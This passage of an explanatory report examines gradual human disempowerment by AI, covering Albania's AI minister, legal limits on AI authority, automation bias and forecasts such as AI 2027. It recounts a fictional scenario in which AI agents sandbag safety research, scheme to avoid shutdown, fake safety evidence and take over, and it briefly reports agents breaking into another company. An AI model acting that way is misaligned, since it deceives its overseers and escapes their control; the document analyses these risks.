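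In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI tested how chatbot use affects people's social lives. They randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT, some with voices, and to different kinds of conversation over four weeks. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. Strong emotional attachment to the AI was associated with a higher risk of these problems, which makes companionship a role worth studying in its own right.

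The experiment was randomised, but participants chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. The chatbot was a general assistant running on a 2024 model, and an app designed to act as a partner could have stronger effects. The study therefore gives reason to worry that AI replaces human company for some people, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

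### Who decided

Most of these changes can be traced to decisions people made. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI gave their staff AI agents and encouraged them to use the agents to build AI. Researchers chose to ask an agent instead of going to office hours, hiring managers took on relatively fewer beginners, and users asked Claude to write their love letters. All of this could have happened without an AI system wanting the role, and these studies don't report any system manoeuvring to get it.

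But even when people make the decision, the person affected may have little say in it. According to The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026), Anthropic was due to make "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on 14 August for subscribers on several plans. An automatic classifier would then approve most actions, instead of the software asking the user before each one. A user who never opens the settings would delegate approval without having considered it, so the decision would be mostly Anthropic's, although the user could still watch the work more closely.

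Users' preferences also affect what AI systems become, because developers often use people's ratings in training. In feedback on Claude.ai, users were more likely than usual to approve of conversations with at least a moderate risk of disempowering them. The paper found that even a model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply. A developer could therefore unintentionally make its assistant more willing to take over users' decisions, without the assistant having any aim of its own. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave feedback had changed.

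AI systems already make a few decisions about whether a person or an AI does a piece of work. Anthropic's agents can delegate hours of work to other agents, so a person may start a project without choosing which parts of it go to AI. If an agent that needs a result checked always asks another agent instead of its operator's colleague, because that is faster, people lose the job of checking even though no manager decided that they should. The agent would still be carrying out an assigned task, and would not need an agenda of its own to have this effect.

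Competition makes human control over these decisions weaker than it looks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement in which people from several leading AI companies warned that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Anthropic says it would probably slow or pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mostly change who was in front. In its stock-market filing, the company describes its heavy use of Claude as a way to strengthen its lead. A manager at Anthropic who wanted people to write the code again would have to explain to investors why the company had given up that advantage.

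Whether a manager freely chose to use AI or felt forced to makes little difference to a young programmer who can't find a job, but it matters much more for what could be done about the problem. Managers respond to laws, taxes, union agreements and promises from their rivals, all of which could change what is profitable. An AI system that was protecting its own position might try to evade the same rules. The pressure to use AI also seems weaker outside the AI companies, since nearly four-fifths of American firms hadn't reported using it. Some of those firms, such as restaurants and builders, may have little use for it yet.

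Separate human decisions could most easily produce a result that nobody chose when they concern training workers. A firm can save money by hiring only experienced engineers, as long as other firms keep training beginners. If most firms do the same, they could all run short of experienced engineers, like the hospital that stopped training radiologists because it expected AI to read its scans.

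## Albania's AI minister and the laws on AI in positions of authority

In September 2025, as he prepared for his fourth term, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that his cabinet would include an AI system called Diella as a minister. According to the Greek news site Reporter (2025), he promised that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. The government did not say who would supervise Diella or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

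Rama had a political reason to make the promise, because Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and Brussels wants it to do more about corruption first. Software also doesn't owe bidders favours, as an official might. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes Rama's argument that Albania is "a country of cousins", whereas technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and doesn't fear reprisals.

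### The title and the job

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, attributes it to the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September, Diella had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to government figures in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. The website's ordinary software still produced the documents, and Diella guided people to them. Awarding a contract is different because someone has to choose between bidders and defend the choice to the losers.

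Diella addressed parliament that month in a video, as an animated woman in traditional dress. The speech described Diella as "not here to replace people, but to help them", according to Channels TV's *'I'm Not Here To Replace People,' Albania's AI Minister Speaks To Parliament*. Diella had no right to speak there, so Rama gave up some of his own speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes him explaining that the presidential decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities.

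A year after the announcement, the procurement project was still in development, and Diella had neither staff nor a budget, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama was still promoting Diella that month in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly, reported in Zëri's *Rama* (2026). He presented it as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, a more modest aim than awarding every tender. There is no good evidence that the software has made ministerial decisions in the more than a year it has held the title.

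### Who is responsible

President Bajram Begaj issued one decree appointing Rama and another appointing his cabinet in September 2025. Both made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these passages. They argued that the president had created a new ministry and given the prime minister duties that neither the constitution nor any law provided for.

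The Court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the decrees applied only to the prime minister and set no general rules, so it couldn't review them as the MPs wanted. It also held that the MPs couldn't bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they hadn't shown that anyone had taken a power away from them. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the Court therefore never confirmed that the appointment was constitutional.

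The judges nevertheless found that the decrees didn't appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers, according to 24-ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026). In their view, Diella is a platform for processing data on public contracts, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. It isn't a ministry either, according to passages of the ruling in Lajmi's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Whoever holds the power by law remains responsible for everything they do with the tool.

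Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) lists the conditions the Court set for public bodies that use AI: a clear legal basis, human supervision, protection against biased results, and the ability to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. Albania was some way from meeting the first condition. In a December 2025 report, the human rights group Albanian Helsinki Committee and the research centre SCiDEV counted Diella among several AI projects that the government had introduced without a clear legal basis. The government's guidelines on AI were not binding.

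Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the Court should have decided the substance of the case, since a minister has to be a person who can take political and legal responsibility. In their view, presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised. The majority's view is easier to defend if Diella only has a title. If software started choosing the winners of tenders, the dissenters' objection would matter much more, and the ruling leaves it unclear who could raise it. A company that lost a contract would probably be better placed to do so than an MP, but it would first have to find out how the decision was made.

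The other legal challenge came from Anila Bisha, the actress whose appearance and voice were used for Diella. She had agreed to this for the assistant on e-Albania, but not for a minister. She sued for €1 million after strangers began calling her Diella in the street and treating her as a member of the government. In early 2026, an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead.

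### The people behind the software

When Rama argues that software has no cousins, he leaves out the people who build and run it. 24-ore's *OCCRP* summarises an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, into AKSHI, the agency that created Diella. Prosecutors accuse AKSHI's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and allege that some of the bribes were cash in wine boxes. The authorities have seized more than €40 million in assets. In August 2025, the month before Rama announced his minister, men with a police siren abducted the technology entrepreneur Gerond Meçe. By his account, they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

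No court has convicted anyone in the case, and prosecutors don't suspect that the contracts for Diella itself were rigged. But the allegations show why officials may still influence a decision after they are removed from it. Someone who controls the data, the scoring rules or the updates could favour a bidder without speaking to the official who signs the contract. Erjon Curraj, an expert on digital government, told the journalists that even the most advanced system depends on the people who build it, supply its data and check its results.

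Nothing in these accounts suggests that Diella has an agenda of its own. But a corrupt official could use it to pursue a private agenda, and calling the software a minister would help to hide who made a decision. This is a reason to take the Court's rule on responsibility seriously even if nobody expects AI systems to develop aims.

### What the law lets an AI system hold

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, so legal personhood doesn't require a body or a mind. In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise the legal personhood of AI. Neither law stops a company or a public office from using AI to make decisions.

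| Position | Who holds it in law | What software can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of property | A person or a company | Manage the accounts and the assets |
| Party to a contract | A person or a company | Negotiate and conclude the contract |
| Company director | In Delaware, only a human being | Run the business and draft the board's decisions |
| Minister in Albania | On the dissenting judges' view, only a human being | Process data and recommend a decision |

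Contract law already goes furthest in accepting decisions by machines. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets two computer programs form a valid contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. An AI agent could therefore buy a firm's supplies for years without being a party to any of the contracts.

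The law on ownership may have a loophole too. In 2015, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, write its founding agreement so that it must follow a program's instructions, and then withdraw. The program would then control the company and any property it owned. Whether this would work is disputed, partly because many states dissolve a company that goes too long without members. A program could also control property without this arrangement if a human owner stayed in place and approved whatever the program suggested.

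Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would close off more of these positions. It would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, declare them non-sentient, and forbid them to own property or marry. The bill will lapse unless the legislature passes it before its session ends at the end of 2026. If it became law, Andon Labs could give a human employee the title of manager and still leave Luna, its AI shop manager, to choose the stock and plan the shifts.

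California has tried to regulate AI's decisions rather than its titles. A law signed on 30 September 2026 bans dismissals that AI decides alone, so a human has to take part. Luna's dismissal of a clerk in August wasn't decided by AI alone, since people at Andon Labs reviewed it. How well such a rule protects workers depends on what the human has to do. An earlier Californian bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required a human reviewer to look at other relevant information if an employer relied mainly on software to dismiss someone. This could include the worker's personnel file, the work itself or a manager's evaluation. Such evidence might reveal that the software had confused two employees, a mistake the reviewer probably wouldn't notice from the software's conclusion alone.

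### Approving 200 decisions a day

Suppose an office uses AI to assess permit applications, and an official has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day. That leaves 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. The official formally makes every decision, but whether they control the decisions depends on how long it takes to check one properly.

The example also assumes that 5 per cent of the recommendations, or ten a day, are wrong, and that a proper check always finds the error. The results below are for an official who picks cases at random, checks them properly and approves the rest unread.

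| Time for a proper check | Cases checked per day | Errors found | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| 20 minutes | 24 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 60 minutes | 8 | 0.4 | 9.6 |

At 20 minutes a case, the office would need more than eight officials to check everything. It may well have bought the software to avoid paying them. The official could do better by concentrating on suspicious cases, but if the software also flags the suspicious cases, it influences its own inspection.

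Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, may also keep the official from using the 2.4 minutes well. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Participants with a reliable but imperfect automated aid missed more events than those without one, because they overlooked events the aid hadn't pointed out. They also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. In *Automation Bias* (2012), a review of research mostly from health care, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled several experiments and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent.

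Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. This research predates today's AI agents, and people sometimes make the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice after seeing a machine fail. But an official with a long queue also has practical reasons to agree with the software. Approving takes a click, while refusing usually requires an explanation, and an official who wrongly overrules the software will get the blame.

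In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make matters worse by making faulty software look legitimate. An official's signature is therefore poor evidence that a human made the decision. The software may still be more accurate than the official. If officials working alone got 10 per cent of cases wrong and the software got 5 per cent wrong, approving all its decisions unread would halve the errors.

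The legal bars still help prevent one kind of entrenchment. An AI system that isn't a legal person can't sue to keep its position, own the computers it runs on or pay a lawyer with its own money, and its owner can switch it off without its consent. If AI systems did have agendas, giving them such rights would make them much harder to remove.

But legal bars on AI in positions of authority do little to stop officials from depending on it. The Albanian Court requires that officials be able to suspend a system, which would be hard in a permit office where nobody could still assess an application from scratch. The software might favour certain applicants because of bad data, a bribed technician or an aim of its own, and the official's signature would not show which.

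An office could guard against this by having officials decide a random sample of cases before they see the recommendation. In the example, ten such cases at 20 minutes each would take about 40 per cent of the official's day. Comparing the officials' decisions with the recommendations would reveal errors that quick approval misses, and the officials would keep practising the work. The office could also switch the software off for a few days each year to see whether staff can still manage without it. Both measures cost money, and none of the personhood laws requires them.

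## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, two forecasts compared

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published scenario of a gradual AI takeover. In it, an AI system still needs permission for its major decisions in mid-2028, but officials almost always give it. Two years later, the system's successor kills nearly everyone. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario in April 2025 with his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published the same month, describes a future in which AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, and people remain in control of it.

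### How Agent-4 gets its position

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which uses each of its AI models to help build the next. The scenario expresses this help as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Work at OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
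| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 writes code under close management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Every researcher manages a team of AI agents |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 codes as well as the best engineer, and much faster |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most employees can no longer contribute anything useful |
| September 2027 | about 50 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research |

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has the AI equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders in March 2027, working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI help, because experiments need computing power and each extra coder helps less than the last. China stole OpenBrain's Agent-2 model a month earlier. The theft keeps the leading Chinese company only a few months behind, and that small gap later gives the Americans a reason not to slow down.

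In AI 2027, Agent-4 develops its agenda through training, without anyone intending it. OpenBrain trains its models mostly to succeed at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only in narrow areas. Because information, resources and influence help with so many tasks, the models come to pursue them for their own sake. Agent-3 tells its overseers what they want to hear but doesn't plot against them. The copies of Agent-4 do plot as a group, and the group wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, although no individual copy minds being switched off.

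This is a more specific version of Christiano's story about influence-seeking, and *AI 2027* doesn't claim to know that training would work this way. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast (2026), Eli Lifland recalled that he and his co-authors had given this outcome a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He said they tried to get the main events right and then had to fill in details, each of which was unlikely.

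### A vote of six to four

OpenBrain's staff notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if the copies had been deliberately doing it badly. Tools for reading the model's internal states also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But Agent-4 already runs much of the company's daily business, including its cyber-security.

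A whistleblower leaks the evidence to the *New York Times* in October 2027, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain. Safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue. The company then makes quick fixes, and the warning signs go away.

People could most easily have stopped the takeover at the vote. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins over the committee with useful work and faked evidence of its own safety. It becomes an adviser to senior politicians and military leaders, who soon feel they can't do without it. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still switch it off, so it waits and takes on more responsibilities. *AI 2027* calls December 2027 "probably the last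 month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

In 2028, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the American military gives it more control to keep up with China. By the end of that year, AI-managed factories are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a peace deal and a joint successor that secretly serves both systems. The successor waits until it no longer needs human workers, and in mid-2030 it releases biological weapons.

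In the alternative ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory and questions them separately. They contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement reasons in plain English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. People keep control, but Lifland told AXRP that this took luck. The authors had tried to write an ending with a longer slowdown but couldn't make the international politics believable.

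OpenAI and Anthropic faced a milder version of this decision in 2026. Both accepted delays of several weeks, which is more caution than OpenBrain's committee shows in the first ending. But OpenAI acted only after its agents had broken into another company, and the fictional committee has seen no incident that dramatic.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal because they object to treating it as something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in an ICML keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, and divided progress into four stages. Researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, early users try the products, and organisations eventually rebuild their work around them. He expects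 the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

Factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which didn't work well. They later realised they could put power wherever they needed it and arrange the whole building around an assembly line. This also meant changing how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan expects AI adoption to follow the same pattern, and he doesn't think AI companies can reorganise their customers' work for them, just as electricity companies couldn't redesign the factories.

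Poor reliability also slows adoption. A firm can safely delegate to an agent that always succeeds at the same 70 per cent of tasks, but if the agent might fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything it does. Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He concludes that a general-purpose agent can't yet do high-stakes work without supervision.

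He also doubts that faster work means fewer workers. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. There are now more of them, partly because people want more scans when scans are quicker and cheaper. This is evidence against the simplest forecasts of replacement, but radiologists still make the final judgement, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if hospitals no longer needed them to.

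Narayanan expects people to use AI as they use a crane, which does the lifting while its operator stays in control. He doesn't think this will happen automatically. He would call it dystopian for AI systems to own companies and hire and fire people, even if the systems were aligned, and he wants laws and politics to prevent it. He would therefore stop the Westworld scenario by keeping AI out of certain roles, whereas OpenBrain stops it by replacing a model that has an agenda. His approach would also guard against gradual disempowerment, but it would have to overcome competition, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to push firms into handing authority to AI.

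### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan defends his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. But he argues that even recursive self-improvement would matter less than people think. The term could mean a model that automatically tests thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, which he compares to methods that have existed for years. Or it could mean replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who now contribute to AI research. He expects the near-term version to improve speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, but not creativity, which nobody knows how to test.

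He also separates self-improvement from three other achievements: humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. None of these implies the others. An AI system might design its own successor and still have to wait 10 to 15 years for clinical trials of a new cancer drug. This is a good reason not to expect a laboratory breakthrough to eliminate every disease soon afterward. It is less reassuring about control, because Agent-5 could become a senator's most trusted adviser without any medical breakthrough.

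*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original 2025 essay, calls self-improvement the group's biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. The group expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce AI far more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay had predicted that automation would increase gradually rather than in one discontinuous moment. AI Futures agrees that there will be no such moment, because exponential growth is continuous however steep it becomes. It compares this growth to Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but would still be dangerous to ski down.

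In its reply, AI Futures also questions whether AI has to learn slowly from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to test them safely and gradually. AI Futures answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from today's AI learning inefficiently, which better algorithms could fix. This is a fair objection to treating the self-driving timeline as a fixed limit. But nobody has yet built an AI system that learns as efficiently as a teenager, and even if one existed, clinical trials would still take years.

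### The fastest adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their forecast on about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. AI Futures Project considers these the wrong cases to study, because it expects the most aggressive users to determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors reported using ChatGPT for clinical decisions. These doctors could use it by opening a website, so they didn't need their hospital to buy a system or train them.

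This figure makes it hard to believe that caution always delays the use of AI by decades. But a doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan still makes the decision. The figure is evidence that AI use can spread rapidly, which is easier to achieve than AI rapidly taking over people's roles. Over time, an AI adviser can in effect become the decision-maker if it is usually right and checking its advice takes longer than following it, as it does for an official with 200 permits to approve.

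AI Futures also argues that its scenario depends on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military, not by most of the economy. AI companies know how to use their own models and face little regulation. For the government and the military, it cites a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the American Defense Department and four AI companies. If the scenario needs only these three adopters, Narayanan could be right that factories and law firms will adopt AI slowly over the next few decades, and a takeover would still be possible.

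### Eight long shots

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario* (2025), Marcus admired the story but thought people were taking it too seriously. He objected that it relied on a long series of improbable events. If it required eight independent events, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening, the probability of all eight happening would be about 4 in 100 billion.

Marcus's result depends almost entirely on the 5 per cent chance he assumes for each event. With a 50 per cent chance for each, the total would be about 0.4 per cent, and with 80 per cent, about 17 per cent. The events also aren't independent, since AI that speeds up research makes later breakthroughs more likely. The calculation is a good reason not to expect this exact story, which Lifland doesn't expect either. But AI could also take over without a Chinese theft or a committee vote, and the calculation doesn't estimate how likely that is.

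Marcus's stronger objection is that each agent in AI 2027 is much better than the one before, but the scenario never shows how anyone would build it. AI 2027 does name techniques, such as training models on data that other models generate. But Marcus points out that this works best in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, and that nobody knows how to generate reliable data about the effects of a tariff or a drone war. METR's results are consistent with this, since agents have improved faster at coding than at tasks that require judgement.

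Marcus also regards superhuman coding as only one of several requirements. The AI systems would have to develop drives of their own and then choose to act against people, which he thought might never happen. The Hugging Face break-in weakens this doubt, because OpenAI's agents spent days on a shared project that nobody had assigned. But they were mostly still trying to get a passing score, whereas Agent-4 planned to take control of the company that built it.

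Finally, he worried that the scenario would have the opposite of its intended effect. He argued that stories about imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money, and that a plot about a race with China encourages both governments to race. He offered no measurements of this effect, but anyone who publishes such a warning faces this problem. In the scenario itself, the committee keeps using Agent-4 partly because it fears that China will catch up.

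### How the scenario has kept pace

The title made the forecast look more definite than it was. *AI 2027* explains in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AI that matches people generally, but that their median dates were somewhat later. When the scenario was published, Lifland's median was 2030 for a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027.

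Marcus had thought it unlikely that agents would be advancing AI research by the end of 2025. Within a few months of that date, agents were writing most of Anthropic's code, though people still chose what to work on. AI Futures graded its own predictions and estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, considered a lower figure of roughly 65 per cent. The table shows how the scenario's dates would shift at a slower pace, counting from its publication in April 2025.

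| Event | In the scenario | At 90% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| Committee vote | October 2027 | early 2028 | early 2029 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | early 2028 | spring 2029 |
| Takeover | mid-2030 | early 2031 | spring 2033 |

The lower rows are the least reliable, because the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development. A group grading its own forecast may also be generous. Even so, an error of a year or two would be small compared with the decades that Narayanan expects. The events so far were also the easiest to predict. AI 2027 describes its forecast up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because that part could mostly extend existing trends.

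In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Coding agents had been improving faster than both men expected. The group's medians have since moved slightly earlier again.

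Kokotajlo had also lowered his estimate of what an automated coder must be able to do with 80 per cent success, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. The best model that METR had measured by spring 2026 had 80 per cent success on tasks of about four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 500 times as long, so reaching it takes nine doublings. At one doubling every four months, a model would get there about three years later, in spring 2029. Kokotajlo's median is almost a year earlier, so he seems to expect the trend to accelerate.

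### Forecasts of different things

Other forecasts seem to disagree even more, but they concern different events. Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, asks separate questions about "weakly general" AI and a first general AI system. The table uses its figures from July 2026. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predictions). Only Duvenaud's estimate is about what happens to humanity.

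| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An AI company prefers AI to all its software engineers | mid-2028 |
| Lifland | The same | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
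| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Duvenaud | Humanity loses much of what it values | 70–80% chance by 2100 |

The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that such AI would arrive before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Their answers therefore imply a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute itself thinks recent test results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

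Someone could expect an automated coder in 2028 and AI that outperforms nearly all judges, therapists and managers in 2050 without contradiction. Coding could come first because computers can check code and the companies that write it are eager to use AI. Duvenaud's estimate is compatible with both dates, because a society could lose what it values long after the technology arrives, or never lose it.

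Narayanan agrees with people who say that artificial general intelligence already exists, if they mean AI capable enough to transform the economy. He thinks the remaining obstacles to that transformation lie in how people use AI, and would gradually disappear even if the models stopped improving. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects to the word "normal" because he expects AI to automate large parts of human occupations. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is therefore partly about words, so a date for "AGI" can't settle it.

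### What they still disagree about

Narayanan and AI Futures still disagree about whether capable AI will quickly acquire roles with real authority. Adoption is fast inside the AI companies but much slower among American firms generally. Albania took a day to give an AI system the title of minister, but a year later the system still had not been given a minister's work. So far, the evidence fits Narayanan's forecast for most institutions and AI Futures' forecast for the AI companies. A government or army letting AI make important decisions within months of its release, as both superpowers do in AI 2027, would distinguish the two forecasts.

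The two forecasts also differ on how much AI can speed up its own development. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something that works and that someone can take responsibility for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days will take about 70, and even instant coding would only reduce it to 67. The remaining steps still have to happen one after another.

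*AI 2027* calculates progress differently, attributing about half of it to better algorithms and half to more computing power, and adding the two. If algorithms improve ten times as fast while computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress is about five times as fast. People can slow this down only if improving the algorithms depends on human decisions. In the scenario it does at first, until AI learns to choose experiments as well as the best researchers.

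METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast is evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. It doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come faster, and agents have so far done badly at open-ended research. If agents start choosing good research questions without help, the human bottleneck Narayanan describes will largely disappear, at least inside the laboratories. But if people still have to choose the experiments, the multiplier should level off well before 50, even as agents get faster at doing them.

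## When AI could do without people, as Cotra and Lee see it

In *AI 2027*, the AI system that has taken control waits until it no longer needs human workers before releasing its biological weapons. A real system's wait would depend on mines, power stations and chip plants as well as software. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that covers all of these, reached when AI systems and machinery could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died.

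Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, studies whether AI could take over the world. She chose this milestone because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. Dependence on people therefore offers some protection against a deliberate plan to kill everyone, but a system might still cause human extinction by miscalculating, or because it didn't care whether it kept running.

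### What the machines would have to do

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to operate robots that repair power stations, replace worn-out chips and maintain the buildings that house them. They could at first fit more copies of themselves on the same hardware by shrinking their models or writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations.

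To keep growing for centuries, the systems would also have to find new materials when the old ones ran out and cope with heat and pollution from their own factories. They might need to protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, disturbances from the sun that can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know today.

AI systems would have to be doing this work already, not just be capable of it. If people still built and repaired the power stations, an AI system that knew how to do it might not get robots into place before the grid failed. Cotra is content for her milestone to depend on deployment because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years, and suggests that AI companies could take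 over slower parts of the supply chain themselves. That is a strong assumption about mines and power stations, given that factories took about 40 years to make good use of electricity.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, sets out why Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could do without people. In January 2026, Cotra thought there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years, and that it was more likely than not within ten. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

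The difference is much larger than the one between Cotra and most forecasters of cognitive work, and it comes mainly from Lee's view that AI would lack the bodies it needs to do without people. According to Cotra, Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

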